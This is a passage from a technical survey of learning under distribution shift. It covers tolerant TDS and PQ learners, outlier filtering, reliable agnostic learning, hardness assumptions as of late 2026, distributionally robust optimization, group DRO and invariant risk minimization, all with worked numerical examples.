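A test that compares moments can reject an entire test set because of a trivial change. Suppose one test input in a million has a coordinate equal to 100. The average fourth power of that coordinate rises from 3 to about 103, and the learner rejects the set, even though this input can raise the error rate by at most one in a million.

A tolerant TDS learner must also accept if the total variation distance between P and Q is small. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gives learners that accept when this distance is up to a constant times ε. They replace the matching of moments with a one-sided condition, that no low-degree polynomial may have a far larger average square on the test inputs than on P. If the test inputs fail this condition, the learner removes outliers:

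1. Find a polynomial p whose average square on the remaining test inputs is far too large.
2. Find a threshold above which the values of p² come almost entirely from inputs that P would hardly ever produce, and discard the inputs above it.
3. Repeat until no such polynomial is left.

In the example, this procedure can discard the one strange input and keep the other 999,999. For any α between 0 and 1, it rejects at most a fraction α × TV(P, Q) + ε/2 of inputs from P. Among the inputs it keeps, the average of any squared low-degree polynomial is at most 200/α times its average on P. A smaller α therefore better protects ordinary inputs from rejection but allows errors to grow more on Q.

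### Rejecting single inputs efficiently

Outlier removal can also produce a selective classifier, which answers every test input that survives and declines the rest, so the learner no longer has to reject a whole test set. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* used this approach to obtain the first efficient PQ learners for several classes when the training inputs are Gaussian or random bits. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs and perfect labels, the running time is d^(log(1/ε)), whereas every earlier PQ algorithm took time exponential in some power of d. With imperfect labels, the running time is d^(1/ε⁴).

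These learners need sandwiching polynomials with a small squared gap. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026) shows that a small plain gap is enough, by making the filter depend on the trained rule h:

1. Fit h to the training data.
2. Look at the inputs where h answers 1 and those where it answers 0 separately. In each group, search for a low-degree polynomial that is much larger on the test inputs than P would allow.
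3. Use the polynomial to find a region that holds more than R times as much of Q as of P, and reject everything in it.
4. Repeat until no such polynomial is left.

Wrongful rejections stay rare because the rejected regions together contain at most all of Q, and so at most about 1/R of P.

The filter cannot require the Chow parameters to match exactly. Suppose P is uniform on [−1, 1], Q is uniform on [0, 1], and h is 1 from 0 upward and 0 below. A classifier that rejects little of P must accept nearly all of Q, but h averages 1 under Q and ½ under P. No region is more than twice as likely under Q as under P, so a filter with R = 2 need not reject anything.

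The largest gain is for DNF formulas, which are true when every condition in at least one of several lists holds. For s lists and a constant error rate, the running time on random bits falls from d^(√s) to d^(log² s), close to that of ordinary learning. There is also a first efficient algorithm for arbitrary combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces under distributions similar to a Gaussian. The same filter gives tolerant TDS learners for all these classes. Whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials is still open.

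The error bound improves too. Let λ_P and λ_Q be the two error rates of h*, the rule with the lowest total error λ on P and Q. If the learner may reject a share η of P, its errors on the accepted part of Q are at most

λ_Q + (λ_P + lowest training error in the class)/η + ε.

The earlier bound was a constant times λ/η. With λ_Q = 1%, λ_P and the lowest training error both 0.1%, and η = 5%, the new bound is 5% plus ε, while λ/η alone is 22%. Errors that h* makes only on Q no longer add more to the bound when the learner rejects less.

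### What to aim for when labels are imperfect

If no rule in the class is perfect, a TDS learner can't guarantee an error of ε. Klivans and colleagues prove an error bound of a constant times λ, plus ε, and prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues improve the bound to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out a flaw in this target. If nothing shifts, λ is twice opt, and the guarantee becomes 3 × opt + ε. When the best rule errs on 10% of inputs, the TDS learner may err on 30%, but ordinary agnostic learning would come close to 10%.

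The proposed replacement is the shift multiaccuracy error of h, the largest value over all rules f in the class of

Q(h ≠ f) − err_P(f).

If this is at most ε, h disagrees with each f on Q at most ε more often than f errs on P. The learner can estimate both rates because neither involves test labels. By the triangle inequality, err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*). The last term is at most err_P(h*) + ε, so the test error of h is at most λ + ε.

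A small example shows how this removes opt. Suppose every input looks the same, 70% of training labels are 1, and the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1". The best rule on P is "always 1", with opt = 30%. If all the test labels are 0, "always 1" errs on every test input, while λ is 70%. To make the shift multiaccuracy error zero, the learner must answer 1 with probability 70%, so it errs on 70% of the test inputs, which equals λ.

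The new target improves the guarantee against unknown test labels, but it can give a worse predictor when the labels do not shift. For example, if the test labels are also 70% ones, the random predictor errs 42% of the time, while always predicting 1 errs only 30% of the time. When P and Q have the same inputs, a learner that meets the new target can still be used to build an agnostic learner with error opt + O(√ε).

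That link also transfers lower bounds from agnostic learning. Stavropoulos uses it to prove that, with Gaussian training inputs, TDS learning of halfspaces to the new standard takes at least d^(1/ε) time in the statistical query model, up to a constant in the exponent. The best known algorithm takes d^(1/ε²), and earlier lower bounds were about d^(log(1/ε)). The same paper shows that the amount of data needed depends on how well rules in the class can fit random labels on inputs from P. If they can fit random labels well on m inputs, the learner needs at least about √m examples, even when the real labels are perfect.

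### Shift detectors and out-of-distribution detection

In practice, shift detectors usually test for any difference between training and test inputs, for example by training a second model to tell them apart. They can be applied to real images without assuming that P is Gaussian, but they may raise an alarm when the classifier is still accurate, and they don't bound its error when they raise none. A fully general test is also impractical because, as Klivans and colleagues note, testing whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples exponential in the dimension. TDS learners avoid this by checking only for differences that could matter to rules in the class.

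Out-of-distribution detectors usually check each input separately and try to flag those that do not come from P. Without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, nobody can learn a detector that always works. For example, if a detector accepts 95% of inputs from P, and half of the unfamiliar inputs are distributed exactly like P, it must accept at least 47.5% of the unfamiliar inputs.

Detection becomes learnable under further assumptions, for example that unfamiliar inputs lie outside the region P covers and a simple boundary separates them from it. TDS and PQ learning don't need such assumptions. They don't have to identify which distribution an input came from, because an input from another distribution does no harm if the classifier labels it correctly.

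## Which guarantees can be computed efficiently for any training distribution?

For a few classes, a learner can meet the PQ guarantee in polynomial time for any training distribution P. This is probably impossible for halfspaces, and even for much simpler rules, although a modest amount of data would be enough. The efficient algorithms for Gaussian and similar inputs avoid this barrier by making assumptions about P.

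### Data and computation

The VC dimension determines how much data a learner needs, but not how long it must run. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that the naive way to carry out ERM is to go through every rule in the class. On 100 bits there are 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) conjunctions, which are rules such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0", because each bit must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter. For 5% error and 99% confidence, the bound for finite classes requires only about 2,300 examples, but no computer could check all the conjunctions.

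When the labels are perfect, a learner can find a conjunction that fits all the examples by starting with every possible condition and deleting each one that some example with label 1 violates. One wrong label can make this method delete a condition that the correct rule needs. Finding the conjunction with the fewest errors on imperfect data is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every dataset. Klivans and colleagues note that exact ERM is NP-hard for other very simple classes too.

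This is a problem for Rejectron, which calls ERM as a subroutine. Even if all the real labels are correct, Rejectron reverses labels on the test inputs, so the class may contain no rule that fits its artificial dataset. It therefore needs the hard version of ERM, even when P is Gaussian.

PQ learning could still be easy if some algorithm could do it without ERM. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes such a case in ordinary learning. A 3-term DNF formula is true when at least one of three conjunctions is true. No polynomial-time learner can always return a good 3-term DNF formula unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. But learning is easy if the learner may return another kind of rule. The formula is equivalent to a list of requirements of the form "a or b or c", with one condition from each conjunction. On 100 bits there are at most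 200³, or 8 million, such requirements, and the learner can delete the ones that positive examples violate.

### Reliable agnostic learning

In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) prove that PQ learning is equivalent, up to polynomial factors in data and running time, to reliable agnostic learning. This model dates from 2012 and suits tasks in which one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. It involves no shift, but the labels may be arbitrary, so the class may contain no perfect rule.

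A false positive is an input with label 0 on which the rule answers 1, and a false negative is the reverse. Let opt₊ be the lowest false negative rate among the rules in the class that have no false positives at all. With probability at least 1 − δ, a positive reliable learner returns a rule with

- a false positive rate of at most ε, and
- a false negative rate of at most opt₊ + ε.

A negative reliable learner swaps the roles of the two kinds of mistake. A class is reliably learnable if it has polynomial-time learners of both kinds.

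Suppose 40% of email is spam, and the best filter that never blocks a legitimate message misses a quarter of the spam, or 10% of all email. A positive reliable learner must find a filter that blocks almost no legitimate messages and misses spam amounting to little more than 10% of all email. An agnostic learner must instead find a filter whose total error is close to the lowest achievable, say 6%, even if that filter blocks some legitimate messages as well as missing some spam.

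Reliable learning is no harder than agnostic learning, because an agnostic learner can avoid false positives by weighting them very heavily. It is at least as hard as realizable learning, because opt₊ is zero in that setting and a reliable learner must then find a rule with almost no errors. PQ learning is equivalent to reliable learning, so its difficulty falls in the same range.

### Why the two problems are equivalent

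Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses a reliable learner to decide which test inputs to decline:

1. Train a rule c on the labelled examples from P.
2. Take the slice of inputs on which c answers 0. Mix training examples from this slice, with their true labels, and test inputs from it, all labelled 1.
3. Run the positive reliable learner on this mixture. It finds a rule that answers 1 on many of the test inputs but on almost no training example with label 0. Decline every input in the slice on which this rule answers 1.
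4. Repeat with the remaining test inputs until few are left or the new rule would remove hardly any.
5. Treat the slice on which c answers 1 in the same way, with the labels reversed.

The correct rule f has no false positives on the mixture, because the training examples have f's labels and every test input has label 1. The reliable learner must therefore find nearly as many test inputs to remove as f would. When it finds hardly any, f answers 1 on hardly any of the remaining test inputs, so answering 0 on them is rarely wrong. The procedure removes few inputs from P, because each new rule has few false positives.

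Slicing is necessary. Suppose the class consists of halfspaces through the centre of a compass, the training inputs are east and west, and the test inputs are all four compass points. The training data don't determine the labels of north and south, so the learner should decline to label either. But no halfspace through the centre separates north and south from east and west, because every such halfspace gives opposite points opposite labels. Within a slice that contains only west and south, a halfspace can separate south from west.

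For the converse, take the spam problem and a PQ learner. Use the legitimate messages as training examples, all with label 0, and the spam as unlabelled test inputs. The best filter that never blocks legitimate mail fits these training labels perfectly, so it can play the part of the correct rule. Now block every message that the PQ learner labels 1 or declines. The learner declines few inputs from P, so the filter blocks little legitimate mail. The learner also makes few errors on Q, so it misses little more spam than the best such filter. (Running the PQ learner on a mixture of P and Q also keeps its errors on P low.)

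Kalai and Kanade point out that Slice-and-Dice is easy to try with off-the-shelf classifiers, for example by giving false positives a high weight. The guarantee then holds only if the classifier meets the standard of a reliable learner.

### Parities are easy and conjunctions are hard

A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of bits in some fixed, unknown set are 1. Adding two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, also adds their labels. Suppose the training inputs are 110, with label 1, and 011, with label 0. Their sum, 101, must have label 1, but 100 is not a sum of training inputs, so its label is undetermined. A PQ learner can label every input that is a sum of training inputs and abstain on the rest.

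This learner never makes a mistake. It also declines few inputs from P, because in any sample of d-bit inputs, at most d are not sums of the others. With 100 bits and 10,000 training examples, it declines at most about 1% of inputs from P on average.

The method fails when training labels are noisy. If each label is wrong with probability 10% and an input is the sum of 50 training inputs, the predicted label is right only 50.0007% of the time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning parities from randomly corrupted labels, and the security of some cryptographic systems depends on none existing. An agnostic learner would have to handle such labels, so agnostic learning of parities appears to be much harder than PQ learning of parities.

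Conjunctions are easy to learn from perfect labels, but PQ learning them efficiently would solve one of the oldest problems in learning theory. Valiant asked in 1984 whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNF formulas with polynomially many terms from random examples. The link goes through reliable learning:

1. Take a DNF formula with s terms, each of which is a conjunction. Whenever a term is true, so is the whole formula, so no term has false positives.
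2. The terms together cover all the positive examples, so at least one term covers a share 1/s of them.
3. A positive reliable learner for conjunctions must therefore find a rule that covers almost that share with almost no false positives. With 20 terms and equally common labels, such a rule is right about 52.5% of the time.
4. Boosting can combine many rules that are slightly better than guessing into an accurate one.

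A conjunction of k conditions is also a halfspace, since it is true exactly when the number of satisfied conditions reaches k. The boundary can lie halfway between k − 1 and k, which keeps every input some distance away. The barrier therefore applies to halfspaces even when no input lies close to the boundary.

### From rejecting a test set to rejecting single inputs

For learners that work with any training distribution, TDS learning and PQ learning are equally hard up to polynomial factors. TDS learning is no harder than PQ learning because a TDS learner can run a PQ learner and accept the test set if the PQ learner declines few inputs. In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved the converse, even though a TDS learner may reject a whole test set without identifying the inputs that caused the problem.

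If the TDS learner accepts, its rule already has a low error on Q, and the PQ learner can answer everything. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between P and Q. Suppose it takes batches of 1,000 test inputs and accepts 99% of batches from P but only 19% of batches from Q. Replacing the inputs of a batch from P one by one with inputs from Q lowers the acceptance probability by 80 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.08 percentage points or more. Fixing the other 999 inputs at suitable values turns the learner into a weak distinguisher, a test that does slightly better than chance at telling whether a single input came from P or Q.

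Boosting normally strengthens such a test, but AdaBoost, the standard method, fails here. It reweights the inputs after each round and then needs a new weak distinguisher for the reweighted distributions. The TDS learner may accept those distributions and return a rule instead of a distinguisher, and that rule is accurate only on the reweighted test inputs. If a region contains half of Q and reweighting reduces its share to 1%, a rule with 1% error on the reweighted inputs could be wrong throughout that region.

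Klivans and colleagues instead adapt a method from 2005 that divides the inputs into regions without changing their relative weights within a region:

1. Start with a single region containing all inputs, and run the TDS learner on the parts of P and Q inside it.
2. If the learner reliably accepts, answer every input in the region with its rule.
3. Otherwise, build a weak distinguisher for the region. Send inputs that look like training data one step to the right and the others one step to the left. Inputs with the same number of right steps meet in the same region of the next row.
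4. If almost none of P reaches a region, decline everything there. If almost none of Q reaches it, any answer will do.
5. After about m² log(1/ε) rows, where m is the number of samples the TDS learner uses, decline the inputs that went left more often than right.

The number of rows depends on how strong the distinguisher is. Each step has a bias of about 1/m, so after m² steps the total bias is about m, the same size as the random scatter. The factor of log(1/ε) makes the bias outweigh the scatter. The rule from each accepted region has low error on the part of Q in that region, so together the rules have low error on Q.

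The running time is polynomial but impractical. With m = 1,000 and ε = 1%, there are more than 4 million rows and up to about 10^13 regions. The proof is valuable because it transfers hardness results. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces that worked for every P would give an efficient PQ learner, and therefore an efficient learner for DNF formulas. Klivans and colleagues also show that certifying an error of ε for halfspaces is at least as hard as learning intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces without shift. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of even two halfspaces.

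The Gaussian algorithms do not conflict with this result, because its proof runs the TDS learner on P restricted to many different regions, and a Gaussian restricted to a region is generally not Gaussian.

### Asking for labels

A learner can also get round the barrier if it can ask for the correct label of any input it chooses. Such requests are called membership queries. With them, Klivans and colleagues obtain a polynomial-time PQ learner for halfspaces that works for any P and Q. For a halfspace through the origin, it works as follows:

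1. Stretch the space so that the training inputs, scaled to length 1, spread roughly evenly in all directions. A reasonable share of them then lies well away from the boundary, even if they all lay close to it before.
2. Choose random Gaussian points and ask for their labels, +1 or −1. Multiply each point by its label and average the results, which gives a close estimate of the direction of the halfspace.
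3. Answer the inputs that lie far enough from the estimated boundary for the small error in its direction not to matter.
4. Set these inputs aside and repeat with the rest.

In n dimensions, each round settles at least a fraction 1/(4n) of the remaining training inputs, so about 4n ln(2/ε) rounds leave at most ε/2 of the training inputs unsettled. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer the finished classifier gives is correct. The learner decides which inputs to decline before it sees the test set, so an adversary who studies the finished classifier can't find an input that it answers wrongly, a protection that Rejectron lacks.

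This learner does not solve the DNF problem because, in that reduction, the PQ learner's "correct rule" is an unknown conjunction inside the formula, and nobody can answer queries about it.

Asking for labels is often unrealistic. The points the algorithm chooses may not resemble any in the data, and a radiologist can't say, for example, whether an image of random pixels shows pneumonia. The algorithm also needs very many labels. With 100 dimensions, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the constants in the paper allow for more than a trillion queries, though the proof was designed to be simple rather than to keep the constants small.

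### Which hardness assumptions still stand

None of these hardness results is unconditional. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ERM is infeasible for some simple classes | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Agnostic learning is harder than PQ learning for parities | No efficient algorithm learns parities from noisy labels | Open |
| PQ and TDS learning of conjunctions and halfspaces are infeasible | No efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas | Open |
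| Learning DNF formulas is infeasible | Refuting random k-SAT formulas is hard, or learning with errors is hard | Both open |
| Some learners that must return a DNF formula need more than polynomial time | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted in October 2026 |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true, takes at least 2^(cn) time for n variables and some constant c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The algorithm is deterministic, so it also refutes the randomised version of the hypothesis.

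Several learning results lost their support when the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was refuted. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) describes one by Koch, Strassle and Tan on learners that must return a DNF formula. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) relied on ETH three months before the refutation. Weaker versions of these bounds may still hold. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds for other problems need only the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, though with a slightly smaller exponent. That hypothesis rules out 2^(L^(1−ε)) time for formulas of length L, for every ε > 0, and the new algorithms are too slow to refute it.

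The results on PQ and TDS learning depend on the difficulty of learning DNF formulas, not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz gave evidence for this difficulty in 2016. *On Learning vs. Refutation* explains that they assumed it is hard on average to show that random k-SAT formulas have no solution. Under this assumption, for every constant c there is some k for which no polynomial-time method succeeds on nearly all formulas with n variables and n^c clauses. The new k-SAT algorithms are far slower than polynomial, so they do not contradict the assumption.

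More evidence came in November 2026, when Vardi (2026) proved in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* that efficient DNF learning would contradict a standard assumption about learning with errors (LWE), the problem of telling slightly noisy linear equations from random ones. In an encryption scheme based on LWE, anyone can use the public key to encrypt random bits, which gives labelled examples whose inputs are the encrypted messages and whose labels are the bits. Decryption maps each input to its label, and Vardi rewrites it as a small DNF formula, so an efficient learner could predict the bits in new messages without the secret key. The proof assumes that for some β between ½ and 1, no algorithm solves LWE with n unknowns in 2^(O(n^β)) time.

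In late November, Anthropic announced fast quantum algorithms for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, variants of LWE whose equations have extra algebraic structure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that these variants no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though the algorithms are too slow to use in practice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, stresses that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. None of this affects Vardi's assumption, which concerns plain LWE on ordinary computers.

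*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an attack on plain LWE that runs in about 2^(n/ln ln n) time. The attack covers either smaller errors or a much larger modulus than Vardi uses. Even if it extended to Vardi's setting, it would be too slow to refute the assumption, because n/ln ln n eventually exceeds n^β for every β below 1.

Whether DNFs can be learned efficiently from random examples therefore remains open, but the evidence against it is stronger than it was a year ago. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) describes efficient algorithms for an easier setting, where the inputs are uniformly random and the learner can make membership queries. In September, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still listed as an open question whether parities with noisy labels can be learned in polynomial time.

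## Does training on varied distributions protect against a new one?

PQ and TDS learners need unlabelled test inputs before they can answer. A developer who has none may still have labelled data from several hospitals, countries or years. Training on such data can protect against a new distribution if the new distribution is a mixture of the old ones, or if the developer has correctly guessed what can and can't change. In other cases, methods designed for the purpose have struggled to beat ordinary training on the pooled data.

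### Minimizing the worst case

ERM minimizes the average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst average loss over a whole set of possible test distributions:

minimize over h the maximum of L_Q(h) over all Q in the set,

where L_Q(h) is the average loss of the rule h on Q. If the real test distribution is in the set, the test loss is at most this worst-case value, apart from sampling error.

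Suppose two models make the following errors on a population with two groups.

| | Error on first group | Error on second group | Error on a 90/10 mix | Error on a 30/70 mix | Worst case over all mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 14.6% | 20% |
| Model B | 6% | 8% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 8% |

If the training data are a 90/10 mix, ERM selects model A. DRO over all mixes selects model B, which is more accurate whenever the second group makes up more than a quarter of the test inputs.

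The guarantee is only as good as the set. Three kinds are common:

| Set | Test distributions in the set | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| f-divergence ball | The training distribution P with its examples reweighted, up to a limit | Inputs that never occur in P |
| Wasserstein ball | P with its inputs moved, up to a limit on the average distance | Movements beyond the limit |
| Mixtures of known groups | The training groups in any proportions | New groups, and changes within a group |

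### Reweighting single examples

An f-divergence measures how far the density ratio Q/P departs from 1:

D_f(Q, P) = Σ P(x, y)·f(Q(x, y)/P(x, y)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. With f(t) = (t − 1)² it is the Pearson divergence, and with f(t) = t log t the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The set contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most some radius r. In effect, an adversary puts extra weight on the examples that the model gets wrong.

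For classification, this changes very little. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove that if one classifier has a lower error than another on P, it also has a lower worst-case error over the set, as long as that worst-case error is below 100%. Minimizing either error therefore minimizes the other.

The reason is that every mistake costs the same. The adversary gains nothing by choosing between mistakes, so all that matters is how many there are. For the Pearson divergence, a classifier with error e on P has a worst-case error of

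e + √(r·e(1 − e)).

With r = 0.5, that is 17.3% for model A and 23.3% for model B. The robust objective and ERM both select A, although B is far better on the second group.

In practice, learners minimize a smooth loss instead of the error rate, so the robust and ordinary objectives can give different classifiers. Hu and colleagues show that for binary classifiers, the robust objective amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more. This makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but still fits it to the training distribution P. In regression, where the size of an error also matters at test time, the steeper loss can make the model more robust.

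Their remedy is to make the adversary reweight whole groups. For the Pearson divergence and a moderate radius r, the worst-case error is then the average error plus √r times the standard deviation of the group errors. With r = 0.5, the adversary can raise the second group's share from 10% to about 31%. Model A's worst-case error is 7.6% and model B's is 6.6%, so B now has the lower objective value.

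Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the class labels as groups. On census records, the group-based method cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Reweighting single examples left the worst-case error at 30.4%. On satellite images, the group-based method did not help.

### Moving the inputs

The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. Versions that also let labels change add a penalty for changing them. A Wasserstein ball around P can include distributions with inputs that never occur in P, such as images from a slightly brighter scanner.

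If moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most K, then every Q within distance r of P satisfies

L_Q(h) ≤ L_P(h) + K·r.

The bound holds because each test input can be paired with the training input it came from. Their losses differ by at most K times the distance between the two inputs, and that distance averages at most r. The bound does not apply directly to the error rate, which jumps at the boundary between two labels. But if a rule is perfect on P and every training input lies at least 0.5 from the rule's boundary, the adversary must move an input at least 0.5 to cause a mistake. With r = 0.05, the average move is at most 0.05, so the rule can err on at most 10% of Q.

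A perturbation set limits how far each input can move, but a Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance, so the adversary can leave most inputs alone and move a few a long way. The developer can't tell from the training data which radius is large enough.

### Group DRO

If the set contains all mixtures of known groups, the worst case is always a single group, because an average of group losses cannot exceed the largest of them. Group DRO therefore minimizes the loss on the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to large networks, on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most of the training data:

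- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The researchers pasted bird photographs onto backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA asks whether a celebrity's hair is blond. Few of the blond people in the training data are men.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions.

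The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, then adjusts the network using the weighted loss. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

At first, group DRO with standard settings scored 41.1% on the worst group in CelebA, the same as ERM. The failures appeared only on new images, because both networks had fitted almost every training example. The training loss was therefore close to zero in every group, and group DRO had no worst group to improve.

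Much stronger regularization changed the result, because a network that cannot fit every training example has to get some wrong, and the objective determines which. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty on large weights, ERM got 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5%. On new images from that group, ERM got 21.3% right and group DRO got 84.6%. The weight penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but stopping training early did.

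The next table gives the results after Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularization for each method. Reweighting means training on equal numbers of examples from every group.

| Task | ERM, average (%) | ERM, worst group (%) | Reweighting, worst group (%) | Group DRO, average (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
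| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Simple reweighting achieves most of the gain on the two image tasks but fails on MultiNLI, where the network fits the rare groups but does worse on the others. If the loss is convex, some choice of weights always gives the same solution as DRO, but such weights may not exist for neural networks.

These gains depend on knowing the shortcut in advance, since someone has to label each training example with its group. Group DRO also protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups it was trained on, so its protection doesn't extend to a bird photographed in a city, which belongs to none of the four groups in Waterbirds.

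### Looking for causes

A regression example shows what can go wrong outside the mixtures. Suppose a model predicts the severity y of an illness from a patient's exposure x₁ to its cause and a laboratory reading x₂ that the illness raises:

- y = x₁ + noise
- x₂ = y + h + noise

The noise terms are independent with variance 1, and h is an offset in the hospital's equipment. One training hospital has h = 1 and the other h = −1. Exposure averages zero in both but varies more in one.

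Ordinary regression gives x₁ a weight of 2/3 and x₂ a weight of 1/3, and the average squared error is 0.67 in both hospitals. Group DRO, which minimizes the worse of the two errors, gives the same weights. In a new hospital with an offset of 10, the error rises to 11.7. Using x₁ alone, with weight 1, gives an error of 1 in every hospital.

The invariance approach compares environments, meaning datasets collected under different conditions, to find such a rule. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, since that relation may also hold in new ones. Features that cause the label are natural candidates. A new hospital may have different equipment and patients, but exposure should still affect the illness in the same way.

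Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction in 2016. For every subset of the input variables, the method tests whether one linear regression, with the same coefficients and error distribution, fits all environments. It returns the variables common to every subset that passes. In the example, only the subset {x₁} passes, so the method returns x₁. Any regression that uses x₂ fails because its constant term depends on h, and the empty subset fails because severity varies more in one hospital. If the method's assumptions hold, including that the environments do not alter how y depends on its causes, then every variable it returns is a direct cause of y, at a confidence level chosen by the user.

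The method is slow, because 30 variables give more than a billion subsets to test. It is also conservative, and Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) report in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that it rejected most of the true causes in their simulations. It also fails if the noise in y varies between environments, because the errors then have different distributions even for the right variables.

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a compromise between ordinary regression and using only causes. It splits the squared error into the part within environments and the part due to differences between their average errors, and multiplies the second part by a factor γ. For a predictor that gives x₂ a weight of b and x₁ a weight of 1 − b, the objective in the example is

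(1 − b)² + b² + γb².

This is also the error in a hospital whose offset has size √γ. Minimizing it therefore protects against offsets up to √γ times as large as those in training. Ordinary regression is the case γ = 1. With γ = 100, b falls to about 0.01. The error in the training hospitals rises from 0.67 to 0.98, but the error in the hospital with an offset of 10 is 0.99. The guarantee assumes a linear model and covers only shifts in the directions in which the training environments already differ.

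### Invariant risk minimization

The pixels in a photograph don't cause anything, so there are no ready-made variables to select from. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with cows and camels. If most cows in the training data stand on grass and most camels on sand, a network can learn to label the background, and then it fails on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of the cows are on grass in one country and 90% in another, the difference shows that the background is unreliable.

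Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns features Φ(x) and a classifier w together. It minimizes the total training loss, under the condition that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in each environment. For common losses, inputs with the same features must then have the same average label in every environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0–4 as 0 and digits 5–9 as 1, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label at a different rate in each environment.

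| Environment | Digit matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, so ERM relies on it. But colour fails the IRM condition, because 80% of red images have label 1 in the first environment and 90% do in the second. The digit satisfies the condition, since 75% of images of digits 5–9 have label 1 in both environments. Using both features together also fails, because red images of these digits have label 1 92% of the time in the first environment and 96% in the second.

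The networks behaved roughly as this predicts. ERM was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM was 70.8% accurate in training and 66.9% in the test environment. The best possible invariant rule would score 75% in both.

### How many environments are enough?

Two environments were enough for the digits because only one thing varied. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model with many "environmental" features, whose relation to the label varies across environments. They prove that with linear features and unlimited data, IRM finds the ideal invariant rule if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, it relies on environmental features.

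Suppose there are two such features, the greenness and the brightness of the background. For cows, they average 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. For camels, the averages have the opposite sign, and the spread is always the same. Each feature alone fails the IRM condition, but their sum passes because it averages 4 for cows in both environments. In a new environment where both features average −2 for cows, the sum predicts the wrong animal. If a third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 were added, the sum would fail the condition, and so would every other combination of the two features.

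In general, each environment adds one equation and each environmental feature adds one unknown. Photographs may have thousands of environmental features, while datasets rarely have more than a few environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' linear theorem also requires more environments as the number of features grows, but they note that two were often enough in their experiments.

A non-linear network can also fail by using the invariant features where the training data lie and behaving like an ERM network everywhere else. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a network exists and can score almost perfectly on IRM's practical objective. It does no better than ERM in an environment far from the training ones, and its accuracy there is close to zero if the environmental features reverse their relation to the label. They do not prove that training would find such a network.

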